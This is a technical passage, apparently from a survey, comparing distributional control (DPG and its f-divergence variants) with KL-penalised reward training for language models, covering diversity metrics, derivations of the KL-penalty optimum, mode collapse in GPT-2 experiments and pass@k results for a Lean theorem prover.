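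Khalifa and colleagues used three kinds of metric. Dist-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number. Self-BLEU-n measures how much each text overlaps with the model's other texts, in sequences of up to n words. It adapts BLEU, a score that compares a machine translation with human ones. The third metric is KL(π‖a), the policy's divergence from the base model.

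| Fault | Dist-n | Self-BLEU | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken text | Mostly misses it | Mostly misses it | Detects it |
| Repetition within a text | Detects it | Detects it if the same phrases recur in other texts | Usually detects it |
| The same text again and again | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |

The sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" has ten different words, so its Dist-1 is 1, the best possible value. A model that writes only this sentence also has a Dist-1 of 1, but its Self-BLEU is 1, the worst possible value. The word "Vampire" repeated forty times has a Dist-1 of 0.025.

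The divergence from the base model responds to all three faults because it has two parts:

KL(π‖a) = average of −log a(x) over the policy's texts − entropy of π.

The first part grows when the policy produces texts to which the base model gives low probability, such as broken text. The second part, the entropy, shrinks when the policy's outputs become less varied, which also increases the divergence. If a policy always produces the same twelve-token sentence, and the base model gives each token a probability of 1/10, the entropy is zero and the divergence is 12 · ln 10 ≈ 27.6 nats.

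Korbak and colleagues later repeated the comparison on six constraints, and their results show why the divergence is needed. They trained GPT-2 with REINFORCE to write negative text. The resulting policy had a Dist-1 of 0.83, against 0.86 for the base model, and a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.93, about the same as a policy trained with a KL penalty. But it was 70 nats from the base model, while the policy trained with the penalty was only 6 nats away. Over 40 tokens, 70 nats means that the policy made each token about six times as probable as the base model did, on geometric average.

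Broken text can score well on Dist-3, the proportion of three-word sequences that are distinct. When Korbak and colleagues used REINFORCE to train a model to use the word "amazing", one sample included "getting amazing ones which is amazing now it and which so amazing". The sample keeps repeating "amazing", but nearly all of its three-word sequences are different. The trained model's Dist-3 was 0.94, higher than the original model's 0.92.

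The divergence is also an imperfect measure, because it doesn't distinguish one fault from another and some divergence is unavoidable. The filtered model for "Wikileaks" has no fault, but it is about 9 nats from GPT-2 because the word is rare.

### Seventeen constraints on GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues compared distributional control with reward training on 17 pointwise constraints, using the smallest GPT-2 model (117 million parameters). Nine constraints required the text to contain a particular word, such as "US" or "amusing". Four required at least one word from a list on a given topic, which was kitchens, fantasy, politics or computers. The last four required a classifier to label the text as positive, very positive, very negative or clickbait.

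Two of the three competing methods used REINFORCE, one with a reward of 1 for texts that met the constraint and the other with the target score P(x) as the reward. The third followed 2019 work by Daniel Ziegler and co-workers. It used a reward with a KL penalty and trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

REINFORCE with the simple reward satisfied the constraints most often and reached its maximum very early in training. It also moved very far from GPT-2 and scored badly on Dist-1 and Self-BLEU-5. For "Vampire", one text made up almost entirely of that word appeared 1,576 times among the samples and a similar one 1,370 times, so the policy repeated itself both within texts and between them.

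On average, PPO with the penalty satisfied the constraints slightly more often than distributional control, but its texts were less varied and its training was much less stable. In 5 of the 17 experiments, it lost most of the variety between texts. Distributional control stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the best variety scores overall. Its satisfaction rate was still rising when training ended and had not reached 100%.

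The most extreme collapse came from using P(x) as the reward. On the "very positive" constraint, the policy produced the sentence about supporting journalism in all 10,000 samples. PPO with the penalty produced the same sentence 4,418 times and another one 3,560 times, together about 80% of its output. Both look like standard notices from newspaper websites. GPT-2 presumably gives such notices an unusually high probability, so a policy can concentrate on them with relatively little KL divergence from GPT-2.

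The experiment with P(x) as the reward uses the same score as distributional control. The two updates differ only in that DPG divides the score by the text's probability under the model that generated it. Suppose there are two valid texts with target probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the policy currently gives each a probability of 0.5. With P(x) as the reward, the first text always gets a higher reward, so its probability keeps rising until the policy produces only that text. DPG's weight P(x)/π(x) falls as a text becomes more common. When the policy's probabilities reach 0.6 and 0.4, the two weights are equal and the policy stops changing. A good target score therefore prevents collapse only if the training objective also aims to match the whole distribution.

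Rare words caused a different failure. For "Wikileaks", Khalifa and colleagues print eight samples from each method. None of the samples from PPO or REINFORCE with P(x) contains the word, although most are fluent, while all eight from distributional control do. The reward methods trained on batches of 256 texts, and only about one batch in fifty from the original model would contain "Wikileaks". Chance may have mattered a lot, since PPO reached 68% on the same word in later experiments by Korbak and colleagues.

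The comparison is also less fair than it looks because distributional control used 2,048 texts per update, eight times as many as the reward methods. More texts might have helped PPO find rare words and train more steadily, but they would not have helped plain REINFORCE, which had already maximized its reward.

A policy that often ignores the constraint will also look more like GPT-2 and may seem more varied for that reason. To allow for this, Khalifa and colleagues did one analysis using only samples that satisfied the constraints, 4,000 per experiment and 68,000 per method, and counted how often each token appeared. Distributional control still had the richest vocabulary. This is the best evidence in the paper that its text really is more varied, though token counts don't measure whether the text makes sense.

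### A small comparison with PPLM and CTRL

Khalifa and colleagues also tested two methods that don't train a new policy for each constraint. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) steers the text by using a classifier to adjust GPT-2's internal activations during generation. CTRL is a model with 1.63 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as the GPT-2 in these experiments. Its developers trained it to respond to codes placed before the text, such as a five-star or one-star review rating.

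Each method generated 100 continuations for each of five openings, such as "The chicken" and "The pizza". The table shows the share of continuations to which the classifier gave the intended label, and the perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts the text better.

| Method | Positive | Perplexity | Negative | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 52% | 29 | 14% | 28 |
| CTRL, same sampling settings as the others | 28% | 77 | 16% | 82 |
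| CTRL, settings its developers recommend | 78% | 27 | 44% | 29 |
| Distributional control | 56% | 14 | 51% | 14 |

Distributional control did best on negative text and had the lowest perplexity throughout. CTRL did clearly better on positive text with its recommended settings, which reduce randomness and penalise repetition, but its codes tend to produce product reviews whatever the opening. Variety was similar, although distributional control's texts overlapped with one another slightly more than PPLM's.

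The perplexity scores favour distributional control because they came from a small GPT-2, the same kind of model that the method starts from and is trained to stay close to. CTRL was trained on different data, so GPT-2 would give even its good texts higher perplexity. The comparison used 500 samples per method and only five openings, so it supports little more than the claim that distributional control was competitive at steering sentiment.

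### The target distribution behind a KL penalty

Khalifa and colleagues attribute the better results of distributional control to its explicit target. But reward training with a KL penalty also has a target, as a short calculation shows. For a policy π, the objective is

J(π) = average of r(x) over π − β · KL(π‖a).

Writing out the KL divergence and taking −β outside the average gives

J(π) = −β · average over π of [ log π(x) − log a(x) − r(x)/β ].

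The last two terms in the brackets are −log( a(x) · exp(r(x)/β) ). This suggests defining a distribution p_β with the score a(x) · exp(r(x)/β) and normaliser Z, so that log( a(x) · exp(r(x)/β) ) = log p_β(x) + log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖p_β).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals p_β. The best possible policy is therefore

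p_β(x) = a(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z.

Maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from the distribution p_β. If a network can't represent p_β, the best policy it can represent is therefore the one closest to p_β in reverse KL. Korbak and colleagues published this proof and noted that Ziegler and colleagues had already mentioned the optimum without deriving it.

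Later papers restate the result for newer models. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that the optimum follows from the objective and doesn't depend on the algorithm, whether PPO or GRPO. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the result with Lagrange multipliers, much as the target for distributional constraints is derived. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that the same proof justifies variational inference, a standard way to approximate a complicated distribution with a simpler one.

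The penalised reward r(x) − β · log(π(x)/a(x)) contains the policy's probability, so it changes during training. This change would normally add a second term to the gradient, but here that term averages to zero, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't bias the updates. Ordinary reward training therefore works.

DPG can't be turned into reward training in the same way. Its weight P(x)/π(x) takes the place of a reward in the update, but the weight's average over the policy's texts is Z for every policy, so maximising it can't favour one policy over another. DPG is useful only because it leaves out the gradient of the weight itself, which would exactly cancel the update.

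### A KL penalty can produce a 50% share

The formula for p_β has the same form as the target for a distributional constraint, a(x) · exp(λ·φ(x)), and the two are identical when the reward is the feature φ(x) and β = 1/λ. In the biography experiment, raising the share of women from 7.4% to 50% requires λ = 2.53. A reward of 1 for each biography of a woman, with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/2.53 ≈ 0.40, therefore has the same target.

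The penalty balances the reward at a share of 50%, even though the reward rises with every additional biography of a woman and 50% appears nowhere in the objective. In the earlier example with four kinds of text, where 12% of the base model's texts mention a female character, λ is 1.99 and β is 0.50. The table shows the objective for several shares, each reached with the smallest possible divergence.

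| Share with a female character | Average reward | KL from base model (nats) | Reward − 0.50 · KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (base model) | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.12 | −0.06 |

Beyond 50%, each increase adds more to the divergence penalty than to the reward. With several features, the reward would be λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + … and β would be 1.

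Reward training with the penalty can handle distributional constraints once somebody has estimated λ, which distributional control has to do anyway. Khalifa and colleagues and Korbak and colleagues both state that reward training can't handle these constraints because a reward scores one text at a time, but this is true only without the penalty. Neither group ran PPO on the distributional constraints, since they considered it unsuitable. They therefore didn't test PPO with β = 0.40 on the biographies, the experiment that would best separate the effect of the target from the effect of the training method.

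### Choosing β for a required satisfaction rate

For a yes-or-no reward, inverting the formula for λ gives the penalty strength whose optimum has a required satisfaction rate μ:

β = 1 / [ log( μ/(1−μ) ) + log( (1−A)/A ) ],

where A is the base satisfaction rate. Dymetman uses this formula to show how little β means by itself. To reach a rate of 0.9, β has to be about 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it succeeds half of the time. If it already succeeds 90% of the time, β is infinite, because the best policy is the base model itself.

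The result is also fairly sensitive to β, so a developer who picks a round value for β is unlikely to get the intended share. In the biography experiment, the optimum contains 69% women with β = 0.3, 49% with β = 0.4 and 37% with β = 0.5.

A single β produces different satisfaction rates for different prompts. At β = 0.23, the optimum succeeds 99% of the time on problems that the base model solves half of the time, 90% on those the base model solves 10% of the time, and only 7% on those it solves once in a thousand attempts. The filtered model succeeds every time on all three. A KL penalty that looks mild on easy problems can therefore severely limit a model's success on hard ones.

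Dymetman proposes that developers specify μ, whose meaning doesn't depend on the base model, and calculate β from it. This requires an estimate of A, but an error in the estimate has a limited effect because the formula uses only the logarithm of A. If A is 0.001 and a developer estimates 0.002, a policy meant to succeed 90% of the time would succeed about 82% of the time.

### The experiments reconsidered

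A KL penalty can define the same targets, yet PPO with a penalty lost much more variety. Much of the difference seems to come from the training settings. The implementation that both groups used starts β at 0.2 and adjusts it during training to hold the policy at a preset divergence from the base model, raising β when the divergence is too large and lowering it when it is too small. Both groups set this divergence to 6 nats for every constraint.

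A divergence of 6 nats from GPT-2 is far too much for most constraints. The filtered model for positive sentiment always satisfies the constraint and is only 1.8 nats from GPT-2. With a yes-or-no reward, the optimum for any β is no further from GPT-2 than the filtered model, so no β gives an optimum at 6 nats. The adjustment keeps lowering β to reach a divergence that the task doesn't require. For "WikiLeaks", 6 nats is too little, since the filtered model is about 8.5 nats away.

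The Pythagorean identity lets us measure how much of a policy's divergence from the base model is unnecessary. This excess is the policy's divergence minus that of the distribution closest to the base model with the same satisfaction rate. The table shows the excess for the final results of Korbak and colleagues, who used batches of 512 texts for every method. The DPG columns are for the version with a baseline.

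| Every text must | KL of filtered model | PPO satisfied | PPO total KL | PPO excess KL | DPG total KL | DPG excess KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain "amazing" | 6.0 | 82% | 5.9 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Contain "WikiLeaks" | 8.5 | 68% | 6.0 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Contain a science word | 2.8 | 100% | 5.9 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Contain a politics word | 2.7 | 100% | 5.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Be positive | 1.8 | 98% | 6.0 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
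| Be negative | 2.0 | 95% | 6.0 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

(For the two single words, the original satisfaction rate rounds to zero in the published results, so these rows use the original model's reported divergence from the target to work out the rate.)

PPO ended within about 0.2 nats of the preset divergence on all six constraints. Where 6 nats was far more than the filtered model's divergence, PPO exceeded that divergence by 3 to 4 nats. Where the word was rare enough to require a large divergence, PPO's excess was about the same as DPG's for "amazing" and smaller than DPG's for "WikiLeaks". Plain REINFORCE had an excess of more than 60 nats on each of the last four constraints.

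So a large part of PPO's apparent disadvantage comes from one unsuitable setting. But the table doesn't show that the two methods are equally good. DPG satisfied the last four constraints only about half the time, and its excess might have grown as satisfaction approached 100%. PPO was also less stable, which the choice of 6 nats may or may not explain. A fair test would calculate β from the required satisfaction rate and compare the two methods at equal rates.

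### The Bayesian reading

The penalised objective can also be understood as an update of beliefs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the base model as a prior distribution and exp(r(x)/β) as evidence about each text. The optimum p_β is then the posterior, the distribution obtained by combining the two.

The Bayesian reading is most natural when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. Suppose a classifier gives one text a 90% chance of being inoffensive and another a 30% chance, and the base model assigns both the same probability. If the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability and β is 1, the posterior is the base model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive, so the first text is three times as probable as the second. Halving β counts the evidence twice, so the ratio becomes nine to one.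 When the classifier is certain about every text, the posterior is the filtered model.

On this view, the penalty is part of the goal. Without it, the best policy writes only the texts with the highest reward, and if there is a single best text, it writes only that one. Korbak and colleagues emphasise that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward prevents this collapse, because the best policy still writes only the highest-reward texts. The collapse is a problem because people rarely want a model that can write only one thing, however good. Korbak and colleagues concede that one good output per prompt may be enough for translation or summarisation, but add that a full distribution still lets developers measure the model's uncertainty.

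They then argue that penalised training works because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. Reward training without a KL penalty degenerates, while distributional control, which matches a distribution without maximising reward, does not. The calculation above supports the second half of this argument, since the penalised objective is a form of distribution matching for every reward.

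The first half needs qualifying for current models. Some developers now train reasoning models without any KL penalty, and those models still write coherent solutions but tend to lose variety. Dymetman reports growing evidence that training with verifiers improves accuracy on a single attempt but reduces the share of problems a model can solve in many attempts, sometimes to below the base model's level. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical study with small experiments, similarly finds that variety keeps falling without a KL penalty. The penalty preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy, which is worthwhile only if the base model is already reasonably capable. Removing the penalty therefore doesn't have to cause all three faults, because a verifier that accepts only correct solutions doesn't reward most broken text, though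 it fully rewards the same correct solution every time.

Korbak and colleagues also list an observation that their account doesn't explain. In a 2022 study of training on human feedback, Yuntao Bai and co-workers found that the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The formula for p_β partly explains this. If rewards under the base model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the optimum for each β has an average reward σ · √(2 · KL) above the base model's. But a policy isn't guaranteed to pass through these optima during training.

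### The differences that remain

A KL penalty and distributional control still differ in three ways despite their equivalence. First, developers set the strength differently. In distributional control they state the required average and estimate λ from it, while with a KL penalty they usually choose β, or a preset divergence, by trial and error. This is a difference of habit, since the formula for β converts one into the other.

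The direction of the divergence matters more. Penalised training minimises the reverse divergence, KL(π‖p_β), while DPG minimises the forward divergence, KL(p‖π). Both would give the same result if the policy could match the target perfectly, but real policies can't. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of variety in reasoning models to the reverse direction, a claim that the next section examines.

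The last difference is that DPG can use the filtered model directly as its target. In reward training, any β above zero corresponds to a finite coefficient, so p_β still gives some probability to invalid texts. If β is zero, every distribution over valid texts earns the maximum reward of 1. As Dymetman points out, a model that always repeats one correct answer then scores as well as the filtered model.

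This difference between the targets is minor, since a small enough β leaves very few invalid texts. It may matter more in training. Dymetman argues that if the policy can't represent the target, a very small β pushes it towards a few valid texts.

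## Which divergence to minimise

Every divergence in this section is zero only when the policy equals the target, so the choice between them matters only when training doesn't reach the target. When the policy can't represent the target, each divergence has its own best approximation. When training stops early, the result depends on the path the updates take and how noisy they are. These two problems are easy to confuse because either can produce a model that has lost variety or still breaks the constraint.

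### Why the reverse KL to a filtered model is infinite

The filtered model p gives invalid texts zero probability, so the reverse KL to it is infinite for any policy that can produce one. An ordinary language model can produce any text, because its softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. The reverse KL is therefore infinite both for a model that errs half of the time and for one that errs once in a billion texts, so it can't guide training from the first to the second.

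The forward KL stays finite because it averages only over valid texts. If the policy gives valid texts the right relative probabilities, the forward KL is 0.69 nats when half of the policy's texts are valid and 0.01 nats when 99% are.

Reward training with a KL penalty avoids the problem because its target p_β gives invalid texts a small positive probability. Dymetman shows that p_β approaches the filtered model as the penalty strength β shrinks, if we measure the gap by the forward KL:

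KL(p‖p_β) = log( 1 + (1−A)/A · exp(−1/β) ),

where A is the base satisfaction rate. With A = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the gap is only 0.0002 nats. The reverse KL from p_β to the filtered model is nevertheless infinite for every positive β.

Making β very small has a drawback when the policy can't match the target. The difference between two policies' reverse KL to p_β is the difference in their divergence from the base model, minus 1/β times the difference in their satisfaction rates. As β shrinks, even a tiny advantage in satisfaction outweighs any loss of variety.

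Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, three of them valid. One policy is valid 93% of the time and spreads its valid answers in the right proportions. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one answer. Their divergences from the base model are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, respectively. The second policy is therefore better under the objective when β is below about 0.064, because the 0.05 gain in validity, divided by β, then exceeds the 0.78-nat increase in divergence.

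### Twenty-seven sequences

In May 2026 Dymetman published an example small enough to compute exactly. Its texts are the 27 possible sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. The nine sequences whose first and last tokens match are valid. The base model chooses each token with slightly uneven random probabilities that depend on all the earlier tokens, and 35% of its sequences are valid.

The policy conditions each token only on the previous one. Its choice of the third token can't depend directly on the first, so it can't represent the filtered model. Dymetman trained it from the base model on the reward with a KL penalty, using several values of β.

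| 1/β | Entropy (nats) | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest widely spread |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats and puts about 49% of its probability on the six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. Under strong reward pressure, the policy almost always produces a valid sequence, but it almost never produces eight of the nine valid ones. Its forward KL from the target is about 6.3 nats.

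Dymetman also computed the best policy of the same kind under the forward KL. It stays varied, but only 39% of its sequences are valid, and its forward KL from the filtered model is 1.02 nats. This barely improves on the base model, which produces valid sequences 35% of the time and has a forward KL of log(1/0.35) = 1.05 nats.

A uniform base model shows why the figure is low. The filtered model then gives each valid sequence a probability of 1/9. After any second token, the third token is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, since the first token could have been any of them. The policy that minimises the forward KL reproduces these averages, so it chooses every token uniformly at random and produces a valid sequence one third of the time.

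The collapse under reward training has two stages with different causes. The first, from nine valid sequences to three, comes from the limits of the policy. A policy of this kind chooses the third token from the second alone, but the third must equal the first. If it never errs, each second token can appear in only one sequence, so the policy can write at most three of the nine.

They don't explain the fall from three sequences to one. A policy could divide its probability among 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions. It would be fully valid and, judging from the published figures, about 0.4 nats closer to the base model than a policy that writes only 000. The penalised objective is therefore higher for the three-sequence policy, but gradient ascent failed to find it.

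In a remark, Dymetman reports a related failure in a policy that sees both earlier tokens. This policy can represent the filtered model exactly, but it collapsed when β was small and training started from the base model. Starting instead from a policy trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. So some of the lost variety comes from the path training takes, even in a model this small.

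Which failure is worse depends on whether the output is checked. If a program discards invalid sequences, the forward-KL policy needs about 2.6 attempts per valid sequence and eventually produces all nine. The collapsed policy needs one attempt but almost always produces 000. Without a checker, users receive an invalid sequence from the forward-KL policy 61% of the time.

The pattern held for eight random base models. With β = 0.02, reward-trained policies were valid 99.6% of the time on average and had a mean entropy of 0.23 nats, while the best forward-KL policies were valid 43% of the time. A transformer conditions on all the earlier tokens, so it doesn't have this limitation, and the size of the effect here is weak evidence of its size in a real language model.

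### One training rule for many divergences

The two KL divergences are members of the f-divergence family, and others in the family behave less extremely. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, derive a single training rule, f-DPG, for the whole family. Each f-divergence has the form

D_f(π‖p) = sum over x of p(x) · f( π(x)/p(x) ),

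where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For texts with zero probability under the target, the term becomes π(x) times the slope of f at infinity. That slope is finite for some divergences and infinite for the reverse KL.

The gradient follows from the chain rule. The gradient of one term is p(x) · f′(π(x)/p(x)) · ∇π(x)/p(x). The two factors of p(x) cancel, and ∇π(x) equals π(x) · ∇ log π(x), so the whole gradient is an average over the policy's own texts. To reduce the divergence, we sample a text x from the policy and apply

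change in parameters ∝ r(x) · ∇ log π(x), with r(x) = −f′( π(x)/p(x) ).

Go and colleagues call r(x) a pseudo-reward. It takes the place of the reward in REINFORCE but changes with the policy. For the forward KL, r(x) is p(x)/π(x), which gives the original DPG rule.

They compared the two KLs, total variation distance, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which adds the KL divergences of the policy and the target from an even mixture of the two. The table shows the pseudo-reward for several values of p(x)/π(x), shifted by a constant so that it is zero when the policy and target agree. As with any baseline, the constant doesn't affect the average update.

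| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | Invalid text | p/π = 0.1 | p/π = 10 | p/π = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π − 1 | −1 | −0.9 | 9 | 99 |
| Reverse KL | log(p/π) | −∞ | −2.3 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Total variation | +0.5 if p > π, −0.5 if p < π | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + p/π) − log 2 | −0.69 | −0.60 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

The forward KL gives very large pseudo-rewards to texts that the policy generates far too rarely. Suppose every text must contain "amazing", which GPT-2 uses in about one text in a thousand. At the start of training, a text with the word has p/π = 1,000, so its pseudo-reward is 999 under the forward KL and 6.2 under Jensen–Shannon. One such sample can dominate a batch under the forward KL. The reverse KL instead gives a very large penalty to texts that the target almost excludes. Jensen–Shannon limits the penalty, and its reward grows only slowly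 as p/π increases.

Total variation is the least sensitive to extreme ratios, but its pseudo-reward is still plus or minus 0.5 when the policy almost matches the target, so the updates don't get smaller as the error does.

### Results by divergence

Go and colleagues tested the four divergences on thirteen tasks, mostly with the smallest GPT-2. The positive-sentiment task gives the cleanest comparison, because its target assigns every text a nonzero probability, so all four divergences are finite. The reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that the text is positive, and β was 0.1.

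Minimising the reverse KL, which here amounts to reward training with a KL penalty, produced the most positive texts, but the other three divergences stayed high. The texts were the least varied, with an entropy of 151 nats compared with 158 to 159 for the other objectives, and they overlapped more with one another. They also had the lowest perplexity, at 53 compared with about 59. The policy seems to have learned a fluent part of the target distribution and missed the rest. Minimising any of the other three divergences steadily reduced all four, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

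The results for single words were less expected, because training on the forward KL did worse than training on the alternatives even when Go and colleagues used the forward KL as the measure. The table shows averages over the four words "amazing", "restaurant", "amusing" and "Wikileaks", with the reported spread in brackets.

| Divergence in training | Texts with the word | Self-BLEU-5 | Perplexity |
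|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 45% (9) | 0.66 | 91 |
| Total variation | 60% (12) | 0.67 | 81 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66% (14) | 0.67 | 80 |
| Reverse KL | 60% (20) | 0.66 | 79 |

The filtered model can't be a reverse-KL target, so the reverse-KL figures must come from the version of the task that uses p_β as the target. The gap between forward KL and Jensen–Shannon is large, but the three divergences other than forward KL are too close together to rank. Variety was about the same for all four.

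The forward KL most likely performed poorly because its pseudo-rewards are noisy. Go and colleagues used 258 texts per batch here, so most early batches would contain no text with the required word. Increasing the batch to 2,048 texts, as Khalifa and colleagues did, made the forward KL less noisy, but it still performed worse. The settings can't explain this, since Go and colleagues tuned them for the forward KL and then used them for every divergence.

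To separate the effects of noise from the limits of the policy, Go and colleagues started from a GPT-2 that had been trained further on film reviews and set the original GPT-2 as the target. The two models have the same architecture, so the policy could match the target exactly. Progress with the forward KL was still slow, and the policy moved away from the target in total variation distance. With the reverse KL, the policy first lost a lot of entropy, then recovered it as it approached the target. Both divergences are minimised when the policy matches the target, so both weaknesses came from the path the policy took during training.

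Distributional constraints gave mixed results. For biographies that had to be 50% about women and 100% about science, all three alternatives did better than the forward KL. The reverse KL came closest to the science requirement but produced less varied text. In another task, GPT-2 had to write about Muslims as favourably as it wrote about Christians, according to a classifier. The average score started at 0.385 and had to reach 0.568. Training raised it to about 0.455 on average, less than half of the way. Total variation did poorly on this task because the base model was already close to the target.

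Jensen–Shannon also came closer to the target than the forward KL in summarisation and code generation. On the sentiment task, the differences between the divergences persisted as Go and colleagues increased the model from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They recommend Jensen–Shannon as the default, though they don't claim that any divergence is best for every target. The results support this default for models of this size.

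### A dial between the two KLs

Kruszewski and colleagues use a subfamily of the f-divergences with an adjustable parameter α between 0 and 1:

D_α(π‖p) = ( 1 − sum over x of π(x)^α · p(x)^(1−α) ) / ( α(1−α) ).

The α-divergence tends to the forward KL as α approaches 0 and to the reverse KL as α approaches 1. Applying the f-DPG rule to it gives α-DPG, with the pseudo-reward

r(x) = min( ( p(x)/π(x) )^(1−α) − 1, M ).

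The cap M is 10. Without it, training was unstable for α of 0.5 or less. The next table shows how α affects correct and incorrect answers.

| α | Correct, p/π = 100 | Correct, p/π = 0.5 | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (99 before the cap) | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 9 | −0.29 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | −0.07 | −1 |
| 0.999 | 0.005 | −0.001 | −1 |

When α is low, a correct answer that the policy gives too rarely gets a much higher reward than one it gives too often. When α = 0.999, all correct answers score about 0 and all incorrect ones score −1, which is the ordinary binary reward without a KL penalty, shifted by a constant. In practice, moving α towards the reverse KL therefore leads to plain REINFORCE, which doesn't favour any correct answer over another.

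The cap weakens the effect of a low α. At the start of training, a correct answer has p/π = 1/A, so for α = 0 the cap applies whenever the base model solves a problem less than about once in 11 attempts. Neglected answers to all such problems get the same pseudo-reward, however rare they are, so the runs with α = 0 only approximate forward-KL training.

An exact formula explains how α trades validity for variety. If s is the share of the policy's answers that are valid, and π_v is the policy restricted to those answers, then

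D_α(π‖p) = ( 1 − s^α ) / ( α(1−α) ) + s^α · D_α(π_v‖p).

The first term penalises invalid answers and the second penalises valid answers in the wrong proportions. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without bound while the second stays finite, so only validity matters in the limit. Kruszewski and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has three possible answers, the second of which is invalid, and a target distribution of (0.5, 0, 0.5).

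| Policy | α → 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 34.1 |
| (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.3 | 10.3 |
| (0.01, 0.10, 0.89) | 1.67 | 1.05 | 1.8 | 10.6 |

The first policy, the base model, is the most balanced but is wrong a third of the time. It is the closest to the target at α = 0 and by far the most distant at α = 0.99. The third policy has almost lost one of the two valid answers, yet at α = 0.99 it is nearly as close to the target as the second policy.

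### The Lean experiments

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on a seven-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which writes proofs in Lean. They used 10,000 solvable problems and held out 200 of them for testing. Training ran for 200 steps, and each step used four attempts at each of 128 problems. They estimated each problem's normaliser from the same four attempts.

They report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 measures coverage. Since they generated 256 proofs per problem, it is the share of problems the model solved at least once.

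| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Problems solved of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 173 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 162 |
| GRPO, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 174 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 172 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 176 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 177 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 173 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 172 |
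| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | 172 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 163 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.2% | 83.5% | 167 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 163 |

As α rises, accuracy goes up and coverage goes down. GRPO without a penalty starts well ahead of the base model, but the base model overtakes it at about 16 attempts. On one test problem, GRPO produced the same proof in all 16 attempts.

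With only 200 problems, a coverage score of 88.5% has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same problems is more precise, but α = 0.25 still beat the base model by only four problems. According to Kruszewski and colleagues, three problems became unsolvable after this training, so seven others must have become solvable. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur about a third of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that α-DPG improved on the base model's coverage.

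The evidence for a loss of coverage at the other end is more convincing. GRPO solved 11 fewer problems than the base model and 15 fewer than α-DPG with α = 0.25. All six α-DPG runs with α of 0.97 or more and two other reward methods without a penalty also solved 162 to 167 problems.

Neighbouring settings also show how noisy a single score can be. Raising α from 0.96 to 0.97 reduced the number of problems solved by nine, while raising it from 0.97 to 0.98 increased it by four. These results don't justify treating 0.96 as a special value, even though it looks like the best compromise in the table, with accuracy 14 points higher than the base model's and only one fewer problem solved.

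Each accuracy score is an average over 51,200 attempts, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of problems. The standard error is at most 3.5 points for a single model and probably smaller for the difference between two. The rise from 55% to about 70% is much larger than this error.

GRPO with the strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) deserves more attention than the paper gives it. It was only 1.3 points less accurate than α-DPG with α = 0.25 and solved three fewer problems, a difference that could easily be chance. The two methods also have nearly the same target, since GRPO's target puts about 96% of its probability on correct solutions even for a problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts. But GRPO minimises the reverse KL to that target, while α-DPG minimises a different divergence.

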